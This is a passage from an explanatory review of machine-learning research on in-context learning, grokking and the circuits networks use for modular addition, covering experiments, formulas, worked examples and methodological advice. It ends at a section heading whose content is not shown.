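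These comparisons concern only outputs, so they can't distinguish solving least squares directly from taking many small gradient steps from zero, which leads to the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues looked for intermediate results by training small "probe" networks to read quantities from the transformer's activations. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order expected from their constructions. But the transformer encoded both non-linearly, unlike the constructions, and a successful probe doesn't establish that the transformer uses the information.

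All of these prompts contained independent examples, whereas neighbouring parts of a text are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what correlated examples do to a linear-attention layer. If the query is independent of the examples and the correlations are not too strong, ℓ correlated examples are worth only

ℓ × (1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

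independent ones, where ρ is the variance of the noise and k measures the correlation (k = 1 means none). With ρ = 1 and k = 3, for instance, 40 examples are worth 20. When the query is correlated with the examples too, it becomes easier to predict. Softmax attention benefited from this much more than linear attention did. Removing the softmax makes the derivation above possible, but it also removes an ability that would be useful on real text.

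### The test in LLaMA

von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but they also hypothesised that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, examined that step. They argue that showing that some weights perform gradient descent on a chosen task is very different from showing that ordinary pretraining produces such weights.

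Shen and colleagues' most important criticism is that the regression networks were trained on the same kind of prompt used to test them, while a language model acquires few-shot ability as it learns to predict text. They also point out that, at LLaMA's width, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This criticism is less damaging, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would have dense weights, and von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction was not unique.

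The factor η/n raises a more practical difficulty because it depends on the number of examples, and a language model has to handle prompts of any length. In the calculation above, η/n was 0.2. If the prompt lists both examples twice, a layer that keeps the factor at 0.2 answers 12 instead of 6.

Shen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA one, two, four or eight worked examples in the prompt, drawn from four text classification datasets. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested them without examples in the prompt. In some copies they changed all the weights, and in others only the value weights of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested that the implicit rule might be. They compared accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. On the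 news-topic data, which they report most fully, in-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures.

Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on news topics was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, while the prompted model reached roughly 69% with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and draws on what it already knows. The regression networks could not have done this, because every prompt had a new w.

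A gradient step on all the examples at once sums their gradients, so their order makes no difference. When LLaMA was given eight examples in its prompt, its predictions varied considerably across ten orderings, and more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with a gradient step on all the examples at once, but not an approximate one affected by their positions in the prompt.

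The token comparison is weak evidence about whether in-context learning involves gradient descent, because Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuned copies saved at different points, with different learning rates, also had little overlap with one another. Fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the simplest construction performs one step per layer. In addition, Shen and colleagues could not search every part of LLaMA for an implicit rule. Their results are still strong evidence against equating in-context learning with ordinary fine-tuning, but they describe the more general connection to gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

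### Matching an example and copying its label

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that a network can solve from its context or from memory. The task is built from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence contained eight drawings with their labels, followed by a query drawing to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching drawing in the context or recall it from its weights, which the paper calls "in-weights learning".

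They tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they took two characters that the network had never seen and randomly labelled them 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the network could not rely on memorised labels. For in-weights learning, they kept the usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

In-context learning emerged only when the data had two properties. First, the training sequences had to be "bursty", which here meant the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. Second, there had to be many characters, each rare. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Ordinary text has both properties, as when an article repeats an unusual surname that hardly appears elsewhere. Giving each character several possible labels, or more varied drawings, also favoured in-context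 learning by making memorisation harder. The architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks with as many parameters, trained on the same data, did not learn to use the context.

The networks kept both abilities at a high level when the characters' frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, as word frequencies roughly do (Zipf's law), but not when all the characters were equally common. Under the power law, they memorised the most common characters and used the context for new ones.

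Copying and regression need different mechanisms. In classification, an induction head can copy a label from the prompt. The labels are only names, so averaging labels 3 and 17 to get 10 would be meaningless. In the regression example, the correct answer was 6, which appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying an earlier answer would fail. The model has to extend a line, which an induction head can't do.

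The two tasks look more alike at a coarser level of description. If the vectors for different characters are perpendicular and each label has its own direction, the score xᵢ · x_q is zero for every example that doesn't match, and the gradient-step formula returns the matching label. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent in context, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a version of gradient descent with a more flexible measure of similarity. But a description that covers both tasks doesn't specify whether a network combines all the examples or selects one, which a researcher would want to know about a language model.

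### An ability that fades with training

Stephanie Chan's team stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always have answered by copying from the context. But in-context accuracy rose and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline.

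Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. Training on more characters, or on characters whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, delayed the loss. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with clusters of token vectors from LLaMA's vocabulary, and the ability again faded wherever it had emerged. These inputs were more like language, but the task was still to label items.

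Weight decay could stop the decline, at least for the length of training. It helped when applied to the MLPs or to the part of the model that processes the drawings, but not when applied only to attention. Since MLPs are thought to hold much of what a transformer memorises, this suggests that memorisation was displacing in-context learning.

A simple model shows when this should happen. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context Versus In-Weight Learning*, write the network's prediction as

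α × (prediction from memory) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the context),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each input. After N examples of a given input, the avoidable error of the memory is roughly proportional to log(N)/N, so it keeps shrinking. The error of the context prediction has a lower limit if some of the labels in the context are irrelevant. Once memory becomes more accurate, α should move towards 1.

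This was tested on artificial data with five common and five rare classes, using a two-layer transformer. With moderate noise in the inputs, in-context learning disappeared as the training set grew from 64 examples to about a million. With twice as much noise, it never disappeared, because memory did not become reliable enough to replace it. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted longer but still faded.

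These runs all had 50,000 updates and used different amounts of data, so they do not directly repeat Singh's longer training. Bryan Chan's team also acknowledges that the theory does not settle the case Singh studied, in which memory and context can do equally well. In some of the team's runs of that kind, in-context learning persisted.

### Competition, cooperation and complexity

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only transformer, which is small enough to analyse part by part. Each context held just two labelled drawings. They found that the final network recalled the query's usual label but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong drawing, so in-context learning had not given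 way to pure memory.

Swapping the two labels in the context revealed which strategy dominated. If training had paired character X with label 24 and Y with 25, the test showed X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for X's label. A network that copies the label from the matching drawing answers 25, while one using the hybrid strategy answers 24. Over training, the answers changed from the swapped label to the original one.

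The two strategies shared most of their components. Heads in the second layer copied a label to the output throughout training, while first-layer heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. When the researchers inserted the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, those from after the initial stage behaved much as they had before. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the behaviour from changing. The researchers conclude that the slowly developing hybrid strategy first helped in-context learning emerge, by building a second layer that both could use, and later replaced it.

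They could also prevent the loss of in-context learning by making sure the context included the exact drawing used as the query. In the standard task, the matching example is a different drawing of the same character, so the match is imperfect. This seemingly incidental detail of the task determined which strategy lasted.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such changes by comparing a network with two ideal predictors, without examining the network's weights. The memorising predictor assumes that each prompt comes from one of the training tasks, while the generalising predictor allows any task from the wider distribution behind them. Suppose training included only lines with slopes 2 and 5, and a prompt gives (1, 3) and (2, 6), which have slope 3. For the query 3, the generalising predictor predicts about 9. The memorising predictor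 uses the closer training slope, 2, and predicts about 6.

Memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss on them, but it is a more complex solution because the network has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training favours simple solutions at first and that the advantage in loss gradually outweighs this bias. More tasks make memorising more complex, so the network switches to it later, and they predict that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. With three fitted parameters, their model predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. The model accounts well for when behaviour changes, but different circuits could produce the same outputs.

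*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) has since linked the two kinds of behaviour to specific circuits, using a related task. A two-layer transformer reads sequences, each generated by one of K Markov chains, and each chain is a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. To generalise, the network uses an induction circuit to count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. To memorise, it pools information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, and its MLPs then supply that chain's stored probabilities.

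The number of chains, K, determines which circuit the network ends up with. Below one threshold, the network memorises without ever forming the induction circuit. Between that threshold and a higher one, K₂, it forms the circuit but later switches to memorising. Gibson and colleagues found that the delay before the switch grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ quadruples the delay. They infer that above K₂ the network never switches, because it can't store that many chains. Two researchers using the same architecture and task could therefore report different mechanisms for in-context learning just because they chose different numbers of chains.

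### Looking for the same loss in language models

In 2023, Singh and colleagues said that nobody had yet documented this loss in large language models. They suggested that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language might delay it, and warned that longer training might eventually cause it.

The evidence from training checkpoints so far suggests, however, that language models keep their ability to learn in context. Shen and colleagues followed the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J through part of its training and saw little change in its few-shot accuracy on news topics. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept improving even as some induction heads turned into function vector heads. So a head can change its role, as they did in Singh's small network, without the model losing the ability.

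Bryan Chan's team produced a related effect in Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as Kingston for Kaitlyn. They then gave both the original and fine-tuned models prompts that named a different city before asking the question. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one. Even when the fine-tuned model followed the prompt, it assigned the memorised city a higher probability than the original model did.

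This result shows that memorised facts can override the prompt. The team presents it as evidence that in-context learning can be transient in real language models, but the conflict concerned the eight facts in the fine-tuning data, and the experiment did not test whether the model became worse at learning new tasks from examples. A closer test would track few-shot accuracy through a very long pretraining run, using invented tasks because memory could help with familiar ones.

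### A checklist for the task

- Find out what the language model's training text rewards. An article that repeats a rare name rewards copying, while few texts reward estimating 20 unknown weights from pairs of numbers. Then measure the relevant statistics in the text and match them. In Singh's 2023 experiments, a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the loss of in-context learning, but with an exponent of 2 the ability never appeared.

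- List the shortcuts, meaning every way to get the right answer without the mechanism of interest, and write test prompts on which they give different answers. Stephanie Chan's two tests could not have identified the hybrid strategy, because one replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1 and the other usually left the correct label out of the context. Swapping two familiar labels exposed it.

- Vary the number of distinct instances, and calculate how well a network could do by storing them. Garg's transformer saw 32 million different lists of weights in training. Using the best of these for each test prompt would have left an error of about 0.2, far above the 0.0006 that the network achieved. With only 10,000 lists, the best stored one would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before, so it was not relying on stored lists. Repeat the comparison at several levels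 of variety and at late checkpoints, because a network that generalises early in training may memorise later.

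## Choosing the training conditions: grokking

In Singh's experiments, networks first learned to use their context and later came to rely on memorised labels. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with networks memorising their training examples first and getting unseen ones right only much later. The term describes how training unfolds, whichever algorithm the network ends up with. For example, networks that grok modular addition end up with an algorithm based on Fourier components, but an account of grokking has to explain why they reach it so late. The delay depends heavily on settings such as weight decay and the amount of data, so a researcher can create or remove it, sometimes without meaning to.

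### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about 12, for example, only from the equations that contained it. For division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the 9,312 equations.

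The network's accuracy on the training half of the table was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around a million steps. With the usual batch of 512 equations, a million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training half. The loss on unseen equations rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, then began to fall again.

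The best-known graph of grokking shows an extreme case. Power and colleagues chose the conditions for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They trained without weight decay and allowed a million steps, whereas most of their experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000. They found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise in the time available. With more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together.

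### What lengthens or removes the delay

The share of the table used for training greatly affects the time to generalise. On the table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, each one-point reduction in that share raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the time roughly five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

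In Power and colleagues' comparison, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. The learning rate had to lie within a tenfold range for the network to generalise at all.

The size of the initial weights matters too. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss typically looks like an L, because any sufficiently large weights can fit the data, while test loss looks like a U, because only a middle range generalises. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its data quickly but generalises only once its weights have shrunk into that range. The researchers used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate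 it on algorithmic data. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as widely observed but its causal role as unclear.

Grokking in this original sense also requires repeated passes over the data. If every batch contains new examples, the network's accuracy on a batch, measured just before it learns from that batch, is its accuracy on unseen data, so training and test accuracy cannot diverge. The tables in these experiments are so small that training has to pass over them thousands of times.

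Many settings affect the grokking delay, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. In the first runs of *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer took 2.18 times as long to grok as an MLP, but the transformer's weight decay was poorly chosen. With better settings, the ratio was 1.11, with mean delays of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP. That difference could easily be chance, because the transformer's delays had a spread of about 22,600 steps across seeds. The two networks still used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

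### The account by circuit efficiency

A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that this conflict drives grokking. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training with weight decay strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

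Suppose that memorising requires 1 unit of weight per example, while a general rule requires 400 units however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 400 | memorising |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | neither |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | the rule |

Above 400 examples, weight decay favours the rule. Generalisation is delayed only if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which two lookup tables, one for memorising and one for the rule, had adjustable strengths. When the rule needed smaller weights than memorising but was slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When they made the rule need larger weights, the test loss never fell, and when both were equally fast to learn, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

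They then tested the idea in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They gave the training examples random answers to get networks that could only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The weights needed varied considerably between seeds in both kinds of network.

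The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule after learning it. In the illustration, a network that has learned the rule from 1,000 examples could continue training on only 300 of them. Memorising those 300 would now incur a smaller weight-decay penalty than using the rule. Varma and colleagues call this loss "ungrokking" and found it when they continued training on small parts of the table. As they made the part smaller, the final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. In the illustration, doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty for both memorising and using the rule, so the threshold stays at 400. Near the threshold, at least six of 200 runs ended with only partial generalisation, one of them at 83% accuracy.

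Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory because Varma and colleagues predicted it from the theory before looking for it. But the theory depends on weight decay, and the most famous grokking run used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would fit the longer wait in networks trained without weight decay. They also leave open why networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorise. They expect a realistic model to need many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. The jump in modular arithmetic is sharp because nothing lies between memorising and the rule, so their theory gives little reason to expect one sudden jump in a language model.

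### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute grokking to a delayed switch from "lazy" to "rich" training. In lazy training, a network keeps the features that its random initial weights compute and learns only how to combine them, much like a linear model, whereas in rich training it also changes the features. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. This requires initial features that suit the task badly, a network that starts out lazy, and an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that test loss follows training loss throughout.

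This account suggests ways to remove the delay. *Position* (2025), which studies simplified linear networks, lists smaller initial weights and larger target values among them, and describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives the two phases mathematically, showing that training quickly approaches the lazy solution and then slowly drifts to a better one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase.

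The two accounts mostly explain different parts of grokking. Circuit efficiency explains why a network leaves a solution that already fits the training data, while the shift from lazy to rich training explains why it found that solution first. The accounts conflict over arithmetic, where Varma and colleagues expect something other than large initial weights to cause the slow learning. Kumar and colleagues have evidence that the lazy-to-rich shift can control grokking in one-layer transformers, which counts against that expectation.

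Delayed generalization doesn't by itself show that a model's features changed. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, published in September 2026, ask what drives the features to change once the network has fitted its data. Their answer is the small error that weight decay leaves behind even when every training answer is correct. They split the target into components and measure how strongly the current features respond to each one. If the features stayed fixed, the fraction of a component left as error would be

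Dλ / (Λ + Dλ),

where Λ is the strength of the response, λ is the (rescaled) weight decay and D describes how the output grows with the weights (D = 2 if doubling every weight quadruples the output). With Dλ = 1, a component with strength 99 keeps an error of 1%, and one with strength 1 keeps an error of 50%. The leftover error is proportionally largest where the features are weakest. Under further assumptions it strengthens the features the task needs, until they are strong enough to change the answers on unseen examples.

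The speed of this process is proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so halving either should double the delay. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small MLPs on addition modulo 23 with different combinations of the two, and the time to generalise followed this rule. When both settings were low, networks were still memorising after 24,000 updates, and with too much weight decay they could not fit the training data. A grid of 1,890 one-block transformers showed a similar pattern, although the theory's assumptions don't hold for them.

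Pracher and colleagues note that models with fixed features follow the same scaling rule, so the scaling does not prove that feature learning is responsible. More direct evidence comes from an MLP trained on addition modulo 97. Periodic structure in its features kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and much of this happened after training accuracy had levelled off. The theory covers only training with weight decay and a squared-error loss. Without weight decay, the leftover error in the formula is zero, so the theory does not explain Power and colleagues' longest delay either.

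### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Language models train on most of their text about once, so the usual gap between training and test accuracy is unlikely to appear. There is also no single test set, because the model learns many abilities from the same text. Anyone looking for grokking in pretraining has to redefine both "fitted" and "generalised".

Some researchers call any sudden improvement grokking. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming puzzles it could not solve at first. After a warm-up with partial credit, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them. This is a different phenomenon from grokking in the stricter sense, because the model had not fitted its training puzzles before the jump.

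Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, came closer to the original definition. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained in nearly a single pass over its data. They counted a training text as memorised from the checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry, so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the end of training. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They counted a question as learned once the model answered it correctly at nearly every later checkpoint.

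Li and colleagues grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and matched each group with the benchmark questions closest in meaning. In the mathematics groups they show, benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for groups memorised later. Accuracy did not jump all at once across the whole model. The model also had to memorise many more texts in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects before its accuracy rose.

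OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many MLPs. After the model had memorised a group of texts, it sent related texts along increasingly similar routes. The difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other.

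Li and colleagues say they have verified grokking in pretraining, but the texts they call "memorised" are those the model predicts consistently well. They acknowledge that when training makes a single pass over the data, the loss on a text can settle before the model has seen it, which is already a form of generalisation. The benchmark questions also test something other than text prediction and may simply be harder. Their results are good evidence that abilities improve at different times after the related loss has levelled off, which is analogous to grokking but not the same phenomenon.

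In the other study, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested grammar with pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", counting an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They counted a pair as "exposed" if the key phrase from either sentence (here "Paula references" or "Paula reference") occurred word for word in the training text. The delay was the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the others.

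The researchers' filters left six of 67 sets of sentence pairs in which they could test for a delay. Five showed a delay, ranging from 100 to 900 steps across three seeds of the 60-million-parameter model, and the sixth showed none. For example, the delay for irregular past participles was 500 or 600 steps. Random splits into groups of the same sizes rarely produced delays that long. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order.

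This study is the cleaner of the two because it avoids fine-tuning and compares examples of the same kind. But exposure is measured over the whole run, so a pair counts as exposed from the start even if its phrase first appears at step 1,900. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which a model would learn earlier anyway, and the random splits don't control for this. The model also hadn't fitted its training text, since its training loss was still 4.00 at step 2,000, down from 7.59 at step 100. The study shows that grammatical accuracy comes earlier for familiar phrases than for unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show the long plateau that makes grokking surprising.

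### Internal measurements at the moment of the jump

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) shows that examining a network when its test accuracy jumps can be too early. The audit mainly tracks effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions a weight matrix uses. A matrix that uses ten directions equally has an effective rank of 10, while a matrix dominated by one direction has an effective rank close to 1.

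Truong trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with the overall size of the weights fixed at a different level in each set of runs, and defined the jump as the first step with 90% test accuracy. At the jump, the effective rank of the token embeddings was typically three to five times its final value. The rank took about another 17,000 or 18,000 steps to mostly finish falling, roughly as many as it had taken to reach the jump. In transformers, the rank at the jump was closer to its final value, at 1.3 to 1.5 times.

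Measuring too early can also hide a difference between networks. Two networks at neighbouring weight levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at the jump, but 42 and 12 by the end of training. The network that ended at 42 had never generalised completely.

Architecture changes when the compression happens relative to the jump. Adding layer normalisation to a transformer, and changing nothing else, reduced the share of the compression completed by the time of the jump from 87% to 25%. Truong ran few seeds for this comparison, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Other measurements can settle at different times, and Truong cites a measure of Fourier structure that reached its later level before the jump.

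Even a long training run can end before the model stops changing. In some MLPs, effective rank levelled off at about 22 after the jump and then fell to about 4 much later. A researcher who wants to describe the final mechanism should therefore keep saving checkpoints after the jump, use a measurement only once it has been stable for a long stretch, and report separately when the jump happened and when the measurement settled.

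### Making the effect visible without creating it

A delay lets a researcher watch the network generalise after it has finished memorising, so it is reasonable to lengthen the delay by choosing a small training set. If the claim is about the algorithm the network ends up with, the researcher should also train networks on most of the table, where there is little or no delay, and check that they end up with the same algorithm. If they do, the small training set only made the algorithm's formation easier to see.

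A claim about the delay itself needs more runs. The researcher should vary the share of data used for training, the weight decay and the initial weights, and report both the settings that produced a delay and those that didn't. Every run also needs enough time. If Pracher and colleagues' rule holds, a network trained with half the learning rate of another needs twice as many steps to reach the same stage, so stopping both at step 20,000 could make the slower one look as if it had failed to generalise. When comparing architectures, the researcher should tune each one separately and use several seeds.

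The most important control for conclusions about language models is the number of passes over the training data. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, so a network has to see them many times. A task with an almost unlimited supply of examples, such as the regression prompts used to study in-context learning, lets the researcher compare one pass with ten or a thousand while keeping the total number of training steps fixed. If the behaviour appears only after many repetitions, it is unlikely to explain what a language model learns from text it has seen once.

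## Checking which algorithm the toy model learned: modular addition

Researchers have explained in unusual detail how networks that learn modular addition work. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime p, so with p = 7 the answer to 3 + 6 is 2. Networks can solve it perfectly with at least two different algorithms, and modest changes in architecture affect which one they learn.

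### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Each input was two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the training set held 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early and began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes over the data.

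The algorithm they found in it starts by placing each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, which the embedding stores as a cosine and a sine. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the values for a and b, following the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer c:

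score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The model needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn of the circle returns to the starting point.

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. Their angles add to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

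| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer first, but adding more widens the gap between its score and the next highest. This matters more when p is large. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is too high by 8. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

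### The evidence for the algorithm

Nearly everything in the network was periodic, which was the first clue to its algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues split the embedding into waves of different frequencies, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

They then looked for the intermediate result. The algorithm requires the MLP to produce ten quantities, the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b at each of the five frequencies. As expected, the weights from the MLP to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions. Along each one, the expected sine or cosine explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

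Ablations tested whether the network depended on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output made the network do worse than guessing. The ablations show that these components are both needed and nearly sufficient, which is much stronger evidence of which algorithm the network learned than the periodic patterns alone.

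Researchers can use the same ablations to track the circuit as it forms. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output scores. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised its examples barely uses those frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore already replacing memorised answers with the Fourier algorithm before its test accuracy improved. Test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

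Researchers can apply these measures to earlier checkpoints only after training finishes, because they need the trained model to identify the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and showed that a similar network can use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally, which in effect made it an MLP. Both learned to place numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

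The Clock has to multiply, since its identity contains products such as cos x cos y. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input. With fixed attention, that route is closed. The second network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two vectors. The average lies inside the circle, halfway between the two numbers in angle, and its direction identifies the "slice" that contains the answer. To get from this half-angle t to the full angle, the network can use the approximation

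cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|,

which needs only absolute values, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The approximation is rough (at 30° it gives 0.37 instead of 0.5), and the trained network used a more complicated version.

The average of two vectors is short when they point in nearly opposite directions. The Pizza's score therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

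In the example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the first circle, so the right answer, 2, scores only 0.22 there. The same answer scores 1 for 1 + 1. Using several circles makes up for the low score, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. With k = 1, 2 and 3, the right answer to 3 + 6 scores 1.75 and the best wrong answer 0.22.

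Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the score of the right answer varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. This "distance irrelevance" should be low for the Pizza and high for the Clock, and it was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each input vector. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect, while in the Clock the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average similarity of the two responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

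A good fit to one formula would not have been enough to identify the algorithm. After isolating a single circle in the fixed-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

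### Which changes favour which algorithm

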